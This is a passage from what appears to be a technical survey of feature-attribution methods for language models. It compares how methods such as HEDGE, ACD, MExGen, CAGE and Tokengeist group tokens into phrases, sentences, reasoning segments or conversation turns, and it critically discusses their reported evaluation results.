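| "good film" | −1.6 |
| "not a good" | 1.6 |
| "a good film" | −1.5 |
| "not a good film" | 2.0 |

### Joining words from the bottom up

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). It takes its phrase scores from a variant of contextual decomposition and builds the tree as follows:

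1. Score every word and put the words in a queue, with the highest score first.
2. Move the top of the queue into the tree. A percentile setting, 90 for text, determines how many groups move at once.
3. Extend each phrase that has just moved by one neighbouring word. Put the longer phrase in the queue, ranked by how much its score exceeds that of the shorter one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree covers all words.

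In the example, ACD starts from "not" and extends it to "not a", "not a good" and finally the whole sentence. Adding "good" to "not a" raises the score by 1.1: −2 for "good" itself plus 3.1 for its interactions. The ranking therefore mixes a word's own score with its interactions, and ACD may attach a strong word to a phrase even if the two don't interact.

Singh and colleagues applied ACD to an LSTM trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences. For one misclassified review, ACD's tree had a positive phrase, "a great ensemble cast", and a longer negative one. The score became wrongly positive only where the two joined, so the error came from how the LSTM combined them.

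In the ACD study, eleven graduate students also tried to pick the more accurate of two models from explanations of their predictions. One model was the original LSTM, and the other was a copy with a quarter of its weights shuffled. On SST, the students beat chance only with ACD and with plain contextual decomposition, and the difference between these two was not significant. The study therefore doesn't show that ACD's tree helped with this task, although the students ranked ACD significantly higher for trust.

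ACD's phrase scores did poorly in a later test by Jin and colleagues, where their correlation with human phrase ratings was 0.37 on BERT and 0.19 on an LSTM. But ACD's joining procedure works with any phrase score. Jin and colleagues combined it with their own sampling-based scores to study a model that identifies relations between people. They found patterns such as "a sister" followed by a person's name, which the model used as evidence for siblings.

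Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, join spans by their interaction instead:

1. Start with each word as its own span.
2. For each pair of neighbouring spans $a$ and $b$, calculate the interaction $B_{ab}$ from Shapley values. For two words, this is the value of the pair as one player minus each word's value when the other is absent.
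3. Divide the size of that interaction by the total of all effects around the pair, where $a'$ and $b'$ are the spans on either side and $\phi$ is a span's Shapley value:

$$r(a,b)=\frac{|B_{ab}|}{|B_{ab}|+|B_{a'a}|+|B_{bb'}|+|\phi_a|+|\phi_b|}$$

4. Join the pair with the highest ratio, and repeat until one span is left.

The ratio is 0.4/0.95, or 0.42, for "good" and "film", 0.13 for "a" and "good", and 0 for "not" and "a". The method joins "good film" first, then "a good film", and adds "not" last. It cannot join "not" directly with "good" because they aren't neighbours.

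Zhang and colleagues checked how often a distant pair had a higher ratio than the best neighbouring pair. Over the first five joins on SST, this happened in at most 3% of cases for BERT but in up to 19% for an LSTM. The Shapley values needed about 1,000 samples or more to become stable, and BERT needed more samples than the other models.

### Cutting the text from the top down

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, start with the whole text and cut it where the interaction is weakest. Their method, HEDGE, has four steps:

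1. Consider every possible cut in every current span.
2. For each cut, calculate the Shapley interaction index between the two parts, with the current spans as players. To save model runs, use only nearby spans as context.
3. Make the cut with the lowest interaction.
4. Score the two new spans and repeat until only single words are left.

The score of a span comes from running the classifier on that span alone. It is the output for the predicted class minus the highest output for any other class.

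In the example, the three possible first cuts have these interactions:

- "not | a good film": 2.0 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.0
- "not a | good film": 2.0 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 3.1
- "not a good | film": 2.0 − 1.6 − 0 = 0.4

HEDGE cuts off "film". Within "not a good", the interaction is 3.0 for a cut after "not" and 3.1 for a cut after "a", so HEDGE cuts after "not" and then splits "a good". The resulting tree contains the phrase "not a good", with a score of 1.6, so it shows the negation more directly than the tree that starts from "good film".

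This rule can separate words that strongly affect each other, because the lowest interaction can be a strong negative one. If "superb" and "wonderful" are each enough for a positive prediction, their interaction is negative, so HEDGE separates them early. This probably explains a result from Zhang and colleagues, who built 2,048 logical functions of eleven inputs with known groups. Half used AND at the first level and OR at the second, and half did the reverse. HEDGE found 99.8% of the groups in one half and none in the other. Zhang and colleagues' method, which ignores the interaction's sign, found 97% and 99%.

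Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on LSTM, convolutional (CNN) and BERT classifiers of film reviews from SST and IMDB, whose reviews are longer. They deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. For BERT, the fall was 0.479 on SST and 0.411 on IMDB, compared with 0.464 and 0.335 for leave-one-out. But they took these words from the bottom of the tree, where each score comes from running the classifier on a single word. Any other tree would have given the same scores, so the test provides no evidence about the tree.

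A second test, which does concern phrases, removes the words of the highest-scoring span and puts them back at random positions. For the LSTM on SST, this lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.020 with HEDGE's spans and by 0.015 with ACD's. The measure doesn't correct for span length, though, and shuffling a longer span disturbs more of the text. Results also vary between implementations. For BERT on SST, Chen and colleagues report 0.124 for HEDGE, while Zhang and colleagues obtained 0.033 with their own version.

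Nine crowd workers saw the highest-scoring word or phrase (up to five words) from each of 100 IMDB reviews and guessed the LSTM's prediction. They were right 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD. The workers never saw a tree, so these results are evidence only for the selected phrases.

### How early choices limit the tree

All these algorithms are greedy, meaning they make the best choice at each step and never undo it. Once "good film" is a unit, "not a good" can't appear anywhere in the tree. Algorithms that cut the text into smaller spans have the same problem. If the first cut separates two words that interact, no smaller span can contain both.

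Chen and colleagues argue that joining is riskier than cutting because there are more spans at the bottom of the tree, so the estimates of their interactions have larger errors, which then accumulate. They support this with one example, which can't show how often the problem occurs. For an LSTM and a review containing "waste of good", joining words brought "waste" and "good" together only at the very top of the tree, while cutting produced the phrase halfway down.

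Comparing every possible tree is feasible only for short texts. The number of binary trees of adjacent spans grows from five for four words to about 1.8 billion for twenty. If each span had a fixed score for how well its words belong together, dynamic programming could find the tree with the highest total score without comparing them all. This wouldn't work directly with HEDGE because the interactions it measures depend on the cuts already made.

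If the starting units are tokens, a bad early join or cut can also separate the pieces of a word, so it is safer to merge the pieces into words before building the hierarchy.

### Taking the spans from a parse

A constituency parse divides a sentence into nested grammatical phrases. A parse that branches in two at every point divides the example into "not" and "a good film", then "a" and "good film". Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, use such phrases to score words and interactions:

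1. Parse the sentence.
2. Run the model once for each phrase and each word in the tree, with all other words replaced by padding.
3. Find the word scores $\psi_i$ whose sums come closest to these results, where $v(S)$ is the target for the words in $S$ minus its value for none:

$$\min_{\psi}\sum_{S\in\text{tree}}\Big[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\psi_i\Big]^2$$

4. For each phrase, repeat the fit with and without it, leaving out all larger phrases that contain it. The change in the word scores measures the interaction.

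In the example, adding up the changes gives an interaction score of 0.27 for "good film", 0.15 for "a good film" and 1.91 for the whole sentence. The largest score is at the top of the tree, where "not" joins the rest of the sentence. If the same fit used every possible set of words instead of the tree's phrases, it would give the Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value.

The number of model runs grows only linearly with the length of the text. Chen and Jordan applied the method to a linear model, a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, on SST, IMDB and Yelp reviews. In BERT, the phrase in which "but" joins its neighbours had 2.1 times the average interaction score on SST and 3.4 times on IMDB. The word "while" interacted strongly when it meant "whereas" and hardly at all when it referred to time, though this comparison used just three reviews. The adversative words also scored highly on their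 own. "Not" scored 4.4 times the average on SST, which suggests that BERT treats it partly as a negative word. Chen and Jordan ran no deletion or human test, so the results don't show that the parse's phrases explain the models better than other phrases do.

Jin and colleagues' phrase correlations have a similar limit. They cover only phrases from SST's parse trees, so they can't show whether some other span mattered more to the model's prediction.

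### Grouping words that are not adjacent

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, allow any two groups of words to join. They argue that a transformer's attention can relate distant words directly, so restricting groups to adjacent words may hide what the model does. Their procedure is:

1. Start with each word as its own group.
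2. For every pair of groups, measure how much removing one changes the attribution score of the other, in both directions.
3. Join the pair with the largest total change, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat until all words are in one group.

For groups $c_i$ and $c_j$, with $A$ for the attribution score and a superscript for the removed group, the measure in step 2 is

$$\phi_{ij}=\big|A(c_i)-A^{-c_j}(c_i)\big|+\big|A(c_j)-A^{-c_i}(c_j)\big|$$

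In the example, the first group is "not" and "good". "Film" joins next, and "a" comes last.

Ju and colleagues tested the method on BERT, using SST-2 (the two-class version of SST) for sentiment and MNLI for inference. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, so the decisive words are often far apart. In one case, "has a" in one sentence belonged with "available" in the other, but a tree of adjacent spans could connect them only at the top.

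The table gives the average drop in the predicted class's probability, in percentage points. The last column is the average across both datasets, both methods (deletion and padding) and both shares of words changed (10% and 20%).

| Method | SST-2, 20% deleted | MNLI, 20% deleted | Average of all settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ju and colleagues | 53.7 | 74.8 | 62.8 |
| LIME | 49.7 | 75.3 | 56.2 |
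| HEDGE | 44.1 | 70.9 | 54.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 42.0 | 68.2 | 52.5 |
| ACD | 39.0 | 61.1 | 47.9 |

Here the method could select whole groups for deletion, so the test depends on the tree, unlike HEDGE's test. It also favours methods that score groups by the effect of deleting them. Comparing versions of Ju and colleagues' own method is fairer. Joining groups at random helped slightly on SST-2 and not at all on MNLI. Joining only adjacent groups, chosen by their interaction, worked better. Allowing distant groups to join as well worked best on both datasets, whatever share of the words was removed.

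The method has to compute attribution scores for about $n^2$ pairs, and its results are harder to read because a group of scattered words can't appear as one coloured passage. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that continuous spans suit the way people read, and they didn't test whether readers can use the scattered groups.

### The Poincaré method

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, reduce the computation by arranging words in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has room for many branches and so represents trees well. A common model of it is the Poincaré ball, which gives the method its name, Poincaré Explanation (PE):

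1. Train two projections of the model's embeddings into this space. One places texts near a point that represents their class, and the other makes distances match the grammatical distances between words.
2. Measure the contribution of words by removing them. The paper calls this a Shapley estimate, but the formula is leave-one-out.
3. Give each pair a cost that is lower if the pair contributes more, if its words are close in the class-based space, and if they are near the top of the grammatical tree.
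4. Join the pair with the lowest cost, add the new group to the list of candidates and continue, much as an algorithm for a minimum spanning tree does.

On Yelp reviews, PE took 2.2 seconds to build a tree for BERT, compared with 16.2 and 20.4 seconds for two versions of Ju and colleagues' method and 70.3 seconds for HEDGE. Deleting the 20% of words that PE ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.352 on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, 0.220 on TREC questions and 0.138 on Yelp. The corresponding drops for the better version of Ju and colleagues' method were 0.195, 0.092 and 0.075.

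The speed advantage is more convincing than the deletion results. PE ranks the words with a separate formula, so the deletion test again does not test the tree. The rival methods also score far lower than in earlier work. Ju and colleagues reported a fall of 0.537 for their method on SST-2, which also consists of sentences from film reviews. PE's costs include grammar and class information from separately trained projections, so a pair can join for reasons other than its effect on the classifier's output.

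### SyntaxShap and generative models

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, use grammar to limit which combinations of words a Shapley-style calculation considers. The method scores words rather than phrases, but unlike the tests above, theirs used generative models. It relies on a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it modifies:

1. Parse the sentence and give each word a level, starting with 1 for the root.
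2. At each level, allow only combinations that contain all words from higher levels and any selection of words from that level.
3. For each word, average the change in the next token's probability when the word joins each allowed combination from its own level or above.

A weighted version, SyntaxShap-W, divides each score by the word's level.

In "not a good film", "film" is the root and the other three words depend on it. "Good" can join five combinations: the empty one, "film" alone, and "film" with "not", with "a" or with both. Adding "good" to these changes the invented target by −2, −1.6, 1.4, −1.5 and 1.5, which average −0.44. "Not" gets 1.7, "a" gets 0.04 and "film" gets 0. The four values add up to 1.3, while the target is 2.0, so the method doesn't satisfy completeness. *SyntaxShap* attributes this to the nonlinearity of language models, but ordinary Shapley values satisfy completeness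 for any model. The method falls short because it restricts the combinations and weights them equally.

Amara and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Mistral 7B on sentences of 5 to 15 tokens. They kept only the highest-scoring half of the words and measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens changed. A smaller change is better. On general statements, such as facts about everyday things, Mistral's result was 0.638 with SyntaxShap, 0.689 with LIME and 0.711 with random scores. For GPT-2, removing one token at a time did better than SyntaxShap, with 0.257 against 0.350.

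The Mistral results are hard to interpret because removing single tokens (0.760) and sampled Shapley values (0.786) did worse than random scores. This may reflect how the model reacts to masked text more than the quality of the explanations. The comparison also included SHAP's Partition explainer, which *SyntaxShap* treats as an implementation of HEDGE. Partition's default tree comes from the text masker, not from the model's interactions, so its result is weak evidence about HEDGE.

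These experiments cover one next token after one short English sentence. The tree-building methods could also explain longer outputs if the target were the log-probability of a fixed continuation, but the tests above used only classifiers. ProxySPEX (2025) found that large interactions tend to contain smaller ones, which is encouraging for trees, but its evidence came from a review classifier and an image-caption model.

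### Readable phrases or the model's own groups?

The methods give different intermediate groups for the same invented model:

| Method | Groups between the single words and the sentence |
| --- | --- |
| ACD | "not a", "not a good" |
| Zhang and colleagues | "good film", "a good film" |
| HEDGE | "a good", "not a good" |
| Parse | "good film", "a good film" |
| Ju and colleagues | "not" + "good", "not" + "good" + "film" |

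A parse gives phrases that readers recognise, but a classifier may combine words in other ways. Zhang and colleagues compared their trees with those of an automatic parser, using an F1 score that is 100 when all spans match. They trained models for two tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (on the CoLA dataset) and classifying sentiment.

| Tree | Acceptability | Sentiment |
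| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 36.1 | 17.7 |
| ELMo | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| CNN | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| LSTM | 12.7 | 29.1 |
| Transformer | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Random | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Always branching to the right | 60.5 | 47.4 |

BERT's trees matched the parse much better than random trees did when its task was about grammar, but hardly better when the task was sentiment. In the sentiment models, words with clear positive or negative meanings often joined first. A fixed tree that always branches to the right, whatever the words, came closer to the parse than any model's tree, because English sentences mostly branch to the right.

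Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' interactions have little to do with syntax. Part of the mismatch could come from their method, since sampling errors and greedy joins also make a tree differ from the parse, and BERT had the largest sampling errors. The numbers are still a good reason not to assume that a sentiment classifier works phrase by phrase.

A reader can't easily tell whether a group found from the model reflects a real effect or an artifact of the algorithm. For example, in a review that praises "lovingly dished out humor", PE first joined "out" with "humor", a pair that may have a real effect in BERT.

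When each phrase has its own score, as with occlusion, the choice of tree doesn't change that score. In the example, "a good film" scores −1.5 whether or not a tree displays it. A parse can therefore leave out an important group, but it can't make the scores it shows wrong. LS-Tree's word scores are an exception, because the fit depends on the phrases in the tree. An explanation can show the parse for reading and separately list strong interactions that cross its phrases, found by searching the model. For "not a good film", the tree would show the negative score appearing at the top, and a note would give the interaction of +3 between "not" and "good" as the reason.

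## How are units chosen for long prompts and generated text?

Larger units reduce the number of model runs for methods that remove text, and they shorten the explanation for all methods. Leave-one-out on the tokens of a 4,000-token prompt takes 4,001 model runs, each on nearly the whole prompt. If the prompt has 150 sentences, leave-one-out on sentences takes only 151 runs. Integrated gradients needs no more steps for a long prompt than for a short one, but on this prompt it still produces 4,000 token scores, which is too many to read.

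### Splitting only the important sentences

Monteiro Paes and colleagues begin with large units and split only those that matter. Their method, MExGen, explains text that a model generates from a given context, such as a summary of an article:

1. Divide the context into sentences, phrases and words with a parser. The user can exclude parts that need no score, such as punctuation or the system prompt.
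2. Score the sentences by removing some of them and running the model again.
3. Split the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, and keep the others whole.
4. Score this mixed list of units in the same way.

The phrases come from a dependency tree. Any branch of up to ten words becomes a phrase, and the algorithm splits longer branches further. It then rejoins some fragments, such as "to" and "the store".

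The rule for splitting first rescales the sentence scores $\xi_s$ so that they run from −1 to 1:

$$\psi_s=2\,\frac{\xi_s-\min\xi}{\max\xi-\min\xi}-1$$

MExGen splits a sentence if its score is among the $k$ highest and its rescaled score $\psi_s$ reaches a threshold. For example, sentence scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.1 are rescaled to 1, 0.4, −0.6 and −1. With $k=3$ and a threshold of 1/3, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues use for a small summarization model, MExGen splits the first two sentences. The highest score always becomes 1, so MExGen splits at least one sentence even if none of them matters much.

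For an article of 40 sentences, each with 20 words and six phrases, leave-one-out on all 800 words takes 800 runs, not counting the run on the full text. Scoring the sentences instead takes 40 runs. Splitting a quarter of the sentences into phrases, the setting for larger models, adds 60 runs, one per phrase, for a total of 100.

MExGen can also use two more elaborate scoring methods, C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME is a version of LIME that keeps the altered texts close to the original by removing at most two or three units at a time, whereas ordinary LIME removes about half the units on average. L-SHAP is a version of the Shapley value that considers only combinations of a unit with its near neighbours, so it misses interactions between distant passages. For larger models, C-LIME's second stage uses as many altered texts as the whole article has phrases. In the example, that makes 40 + 240 =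 280 runs, more than leave-one-out on every phrase would need. It is far fewer runs only when compared with applying C-LIME to all 800 words, which would take 4,000 runs at five per word.

### What a search from large to small can miss

A sentence can score near zero even though its parts matter. If a model recommends a hotel, one phrase in "it is cheap but an hour from the beach" might score +0.6 and another −0.6. The sentence then scores about zero, so MExGen never splits it. Two sentences that repeat the same fact also get low scores from leave-one-out, as redundant words do. C-LIME can detect this because some of its altered texts lack both sentences, but for larger models Monteiro Paes and colleagues score sentences only with leave-one-out. Users can also choose which sentences to split, which helps if they already suspect a particular passage.

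The result also depends on how the method measures a change in the output. If the model provides probabilities, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the original output's tokens. If the model returns only text, MExGen measures how similar the new output is to the original. In one example, a model is asked where Beyoncé was born and answers "She was born and raised in Houston". Removing "and raised" from the context changes the answer to "She was born in Houston", and the similarity falls from 1.0 to 0.4. The birthplace stays the same, so the score for "raised" reflects only the change in wording.

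The two kinds of target can rank units quite differently. The rank correlation between scores from log-probabilities and scores from BERTScore, a similarity measure, was 0.58 in summarization and 0.47 in question answering.

### How well MExGen works

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on two collections of news articles (XSUM and CNN/DM) and on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They removed units in order of score per token, highest first, until 20% of the text was gone. They plotted how far the target fell as text was removed and measured the area under that curve. A larger area is better, but the rows below use different targets, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

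| Model | Dataset | SHAP's Partition explainer | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBART | XSUM | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| DistilBART | CNN/DM | 9.7 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| Flan-UL2 | XSUM | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | CNN/DM | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Flan-T5-Large | SQuAD | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | XSUM | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
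| Llama 3 8B | CNN/DM | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | SQuAD | 38.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 |

MExGen outperformed the Partition explainer in seven of eight cases, although the Partition explainer had at least as many model runs. Leave-one-out performed nearly as well as the more elaborate methods, so it is a sensible first choice when each run takes a lot of compute.

The comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from the units, because the Partition explainer also uses a different scoring algorithm. In a separate test on DistilBART, Captum's version of LIME used the same units and number of runs as C-LIME, and C-LIME still did clearly better. At least part of the advantage therefore comes from removing only a few units at a time.

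Asking the model which passages it used takes even less computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the units and asked two models to rank them. On XSUM, the ranking by IBM's Granite 3.3 reached an area of 9.5, compared with 18.9 for C-LIME using log-probabilities. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, came closer to C-LIME, with 13.5 against 14.1 on CNN/DM. Newer models may do better, but this method only gives the order of the units, without a score for each.

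Of the choices made by 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56.2% favoured the mixed units and 43.8% favoured whole sentences, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Units that the user defines

When a prompt has a known structure, the user can define the units without a search. In Captum, the user writes the prompt as a template with slots. The earlier prompt about Dave has slots for his name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. Only the slots get scores, and the rest of the prompt stays fixed.

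The user can provide replacement values for absent slots, such as "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her", instead of leaving them empty. Each score then compares the original value with its replacement. Compared with "Seattle", "Palm Coast" makes "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely. A single score for the whole list of hobbies would partly hide these opposite effects, so it helps to check the scores for separate parts of the output too.

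Replacing one slot at a time can create false combinations such as "Seattle, FL". A mask prevents this by giving slots that should change together the same group number. The tutorial puts city and state in one group, so "Palm Coast" and "FL" always change together, to "Seattle, WA" or "Boston, MA". Four name-and-pronoun pairs, two places and five occupations give 40 possible sets of replacements. The tutorial averages over three random draws, so the result depends less on any single draw but still depends a good deal on which sets are drawn.

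A slot can also hold a long passage. In another example from the tutorial, the prompt contains four sample film reviews with their labels, followed by a review for the model to classify. Each sample is one unit, so exact Shapley values need only 16 combinations, however long the samples are. All four samples made the correct label less likely. The same approach would suit a prompt with five retrieved documents, which would need 32 combinations.

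The tutorial's gradient-based method, written for Captum 0.7, accepts only tokens as units. A user can still add up the token scores for "Palm Coast, FL", since with integrated gradients the sum equals the score for the merged phrase. But the sum doesn't reproduce the comparison with "Seattle, WA", because the method compares the text with a baseline embedding instead of another city.

Templates also can't score words outside their slots. In the Dave prompt, integrated gradients gave one such word, "lives", its highest score. Anyone who designs a template should therefore check once, with tokens or whole words, that the fixed text has little effect.

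### Averaging token scores into sentence scores

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, start from token scores and pool them into sentences. Their method, CAGE, is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer:

1. Attribute each generated token to every token before it, in the prompt and in the output. The result is a table with one row per generated token.
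2. Divide the prompt and the output into sentences.
3. For each pair of sentences, average all the scores in the block of the table where their tokens meet.

If a generated sentence has 10 tokens and a prompt sentence has 20, the block contains 200 scores, and their average measures the influence of the prompt sentence on the generated one. Methods that remove text remove whole sentences, so they don't need to average token scores.

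Averaging favours short sentences. Suppose two prompt sentences each have a total attribution of 0.4 for a generated token, but one has five tokens and the other has 20. Their averages are 0.08 and 0.02. CAGE then sets negative values to zero and rescales each row so that it adds up to one. If these were the only two sentences, the short one would get 80% of the influence.

The rescaled table, $A$, is a graph of sentences. Many earlier methods count only the direct influence of the prompt on the answer, but CAGE also follows the influence that passes through the model's intermediate sentences. If $Y_t$ is the total influence on sentence $t$, then

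$$Y_t=A_t+\sum_{i<t}A_{t,i}\,Y_i$$

Suppose the model writes an intermediate sentence that depends 90% on prompt sentence 1 and 10% on prompt sentence 2. Its answer then depends 10% on sentence 1, 30% on sentence 2 and 60% on the intermediate sentence. If we count only direct influence, sentence 2 looks three times as important as sentence 1. If we also count influence through the intermediate sentence, sentence 1 gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and sentence 2 gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

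Walker and Ewetz tested this on maths problems with "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. They measured coverage, the fraction of real sentences whose share of the total influence was within 50% of an equal share. The table averages their results for four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Scoring method | Source of sentence scores | Coverage, direct influence | Coverage, CAGE |
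| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | averaged token scores | 0.419 | 0.445 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | averaged token scores | 0.356 | 0.388 |
| Context length probing | removed sentences | 0.411 | 0.472 |
| ReAGent | replaced sentences | 0.252 | 0.451 |
| Sentence removal | removed sentences | 0.230 | 0.431 |

The gains are small when sentence scores are averages of token scores, and the only three cases where CAGE did worse are of this kind. This may be because removing a prompt sentence has little direct effect once the model has restated its content, so methods that remove sentences gain the most from including indirect influence.

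CAGE also did better in every comparison in a test that removed the highest-scoring prompt sentences, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. All these gains come from the graph. Walker and Ewetz didn't compare sentences with tokens, so the results don't show which unit is better.

### Segments of a reasoning trace

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) splits the reasoning trace wherever a new paragraph starts with an expression such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Each segment roughly corresponds to one step, such as a new attempt or a check.

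They argue that removing segments would underestimate the early ones, because the later text still contains their results. Instead, they calculate each token's integrated-gradients score for the correct final answer. For a segment $S$ with $N$ tokens and token scores $s_j$, they define

$$\mathrm{Strength}(S)=\frac{\sum_{j\in S}|s_j|}{\sqrt N},\qquad \mathrm{Consistency}(S)=\frac{\big|\sum_{j\in S}s_j\big|}{\sum_{j\in S}|s_j|}$$

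Dividing by $\sqrt N$ is a compromise between a sum, which favours long segments, and a mean. Consistency is 1 when all scores have the same sign and 0 when they cancel out. For example, a segment with scores of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2 has a strength of 0.4 and a consistency of 0.25. A segment with four scores of 0.2 has the same strength but a consistency of 1.

Wang and colleagues keep the strongest segments until they account for 70% of the total strength, then discard those with a consistency above 0.8 because they regard very consistent segments as shallow, such as a needless explanation of the final answer. In the example, this keeps the segment with mixed signs and discards the other. That may be sensible for choosing training material, but someone trying to learn what supported the answer would probably want to see the discarded segment.

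The remaining segments, about a third of the total, contain 45% of the tokens. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on traces for 817 maths problems, training them to predict only the tokens in these segments. The table shows the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks for different choices of training tokens. "Greedy" means that the model always picks the most likely next token.

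| Tokens used for training | Greedy | Sampled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole trace | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Random segments | 45.1 | 50.8 |
| Tokens with the highest scores | 45.2 | 50.3 |
| Tokens with the largest absolute scores | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| Segments whose removal lowers confidence | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| Segments with high strength | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| The same, without very consistent segments | 46.9 | 51.7 |

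Segments did better than single tokens by less than one point. With greedy decoding, the output was also shorter, at 13,506 tokens compared with 16,520 when training on the whole trace.

The 2.1-point gain in greedy accuracy is fragile because it depends on four problems. The model solved 12 of the 30 competition problems in AIME24 instead of eight, which alone adds 2.2 points to the six-benchmark average. The sampled results, which use up to 32 answers per problem, are more reliable and show a gain of 0.8 points. Even a clear gain would show only that the chosen segments are useful for training, not that their scores correctly explain the answer.

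### Turns of a conversation

In a conversation with an AI agent, a natural unit is the turn, meaning one user message, model reply or tool result. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) uses three sizes of unit together. It computes token scores, usually from attention weights, and combines them into sentence scores. Each turn then gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence.

Tokengeist selects up to three turns this way. If the model wrote one of them, Tokengeist repeats the procedure with that turn as the new target. It stops at user and system messages. When it reaches a tool result, it goes back to the turn in which the model called the tool. Like CAGE, it follows influence through generated text, but keeps only the strongest connections.

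In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single pass gives the highest score to the tool result just before the claim, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Repeating the search leads to an earlier turn where the model decided the customer was eligible, and then to the customer's stated health reason and the insurance record.

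Tang and colleagues tested the method on 3,592 target passages from two collections of agent conversations, ConFETTI and TauBench. With Llama 3.1 8B and average attention weights, a single pass found 18.6% of the original sources in TauBench, and the repeated search found 89.1%. GPT models produced the reference answers, with some human checking, so these figures measure agreement with those answers, not with the model's computation.

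In ConFETTI, the repeated search was much better at finding the right turns than the right words inside them, scoring 81.4 out of 100 for identifying turns but 47.0 for overlap with the relevant passages. A user who needs the exact passage would have to search the chosen turns again with smaller units.

### When smaller units help

The best unit size can depend on how a method combines token scores. Suppose one sentence has 40 tokens that each receive 0.01 of the model's attention, and another has five tokens that each receive 0.05. Summing the scores ranks the long sentence higher, 0.40 to 0.25. AttnTrace, one of the methods that Tang and colleagues tested, uses only the five highest-scoring tokens in each segment, so the short sentence scores five times as high. Splitting the text into words would largely remove this difference between the methods, because few words have more than five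 tokens.

Tang and colleagues compared unit sizes on ten conversations from each collection and used sentences for all methods in their main experiments. AttnTrace did poorly in those experiments. On TauBench with Llama 3.1, it scored 20.2 for recovering the connections between turns, compared with 52.5 for average attention. Some of that gap could come from the choice of unit, so the methods may rank differently with words or phrases.

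Smaller units can also be slow to attribute. Even with sentences as units, the repeated search with AttnTrace took about 12 seconds per target on ConFETTI, compared with 0.6 seconds for average attention, because AttnTrace runs the model on 30 random selections of the context at every step.

Research on citations in generated text gives reasons both for and against smaller units. Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cao and Wang in support of citations for parts of sentences, which can make a text easier to verify by showing exactly which claims have support. They also cite *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) for the risk that smaller units can make attribution worse when they break up useful context.

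Names and numbers are a good reason to split a sentence into smaller units. Suppose a model's answer gives a cost of $4.2 million, and the highest-scoring sentence in the prompt is "The 2019 report puts the cost at $4.2 million and the completion date at June 2021." The sentence score doesn't show whether the model relied on the amount, the date or the mention of a report. Splitting only this sentence into words, with "$4.2 million" and "June 2021" each kept whole, would show this with 14 more leave-one-out runs. Splitting the amount further would be a mistake, because removing only the "4" leaves a different number in the prompt.

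## Do larger units make explanations more stable and easier to read?

Sentence scores are more stable than token scores when an explainer estimates them by removing random parts of a text, mainly because a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. The evidence for other benefits is weaker, and some of it comes from comparisons whose design favours one unit size.

Zafar and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of tokens and sentences. They used four classifiers: BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. The texts came from three datasets:

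- **IMDB:** film reviews, positive or negative, with an average of 232 words in 10 sentences.
- **Medical:** abstracts about five groups of diseases, with 184 words in 8 sentences.
- **Wiki:** Wikipedia articles with a promotional or neutral tone, with 2,603 words in 117 sentences.

### Three tests of stability

For each text, Zafar and colleagues selected the 25% of units with the highest scores and compared the selections from two explanations. Their measure of overlap is the number of units in both selections divided by the number in at least one. If two explanations select two sentences each and have one in common, the overlap is 1/3. They made three comparisons:

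- **Retrained model:** a second classifier has the same training but different random starting weights. A high overlap counts as good.
- **Untrained model:** a copy of the classifier has random weights in every layer after the encoder, the part that turns text into vectors. A low overlap counts as good, because an explanation should depend on what the classifier has learned.
- **Repeated runs:** SHAP explains the same prediction ten times with new random samples. A high overlap counts as good.

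The table shows the overlap for sentences minus the overlap for tokens, in percentage points. Each range covers the median differences for the four models, with SHAP treating each sentence as one unit.

| Dataset | Retrained model | Untrained model | Repeated runs |
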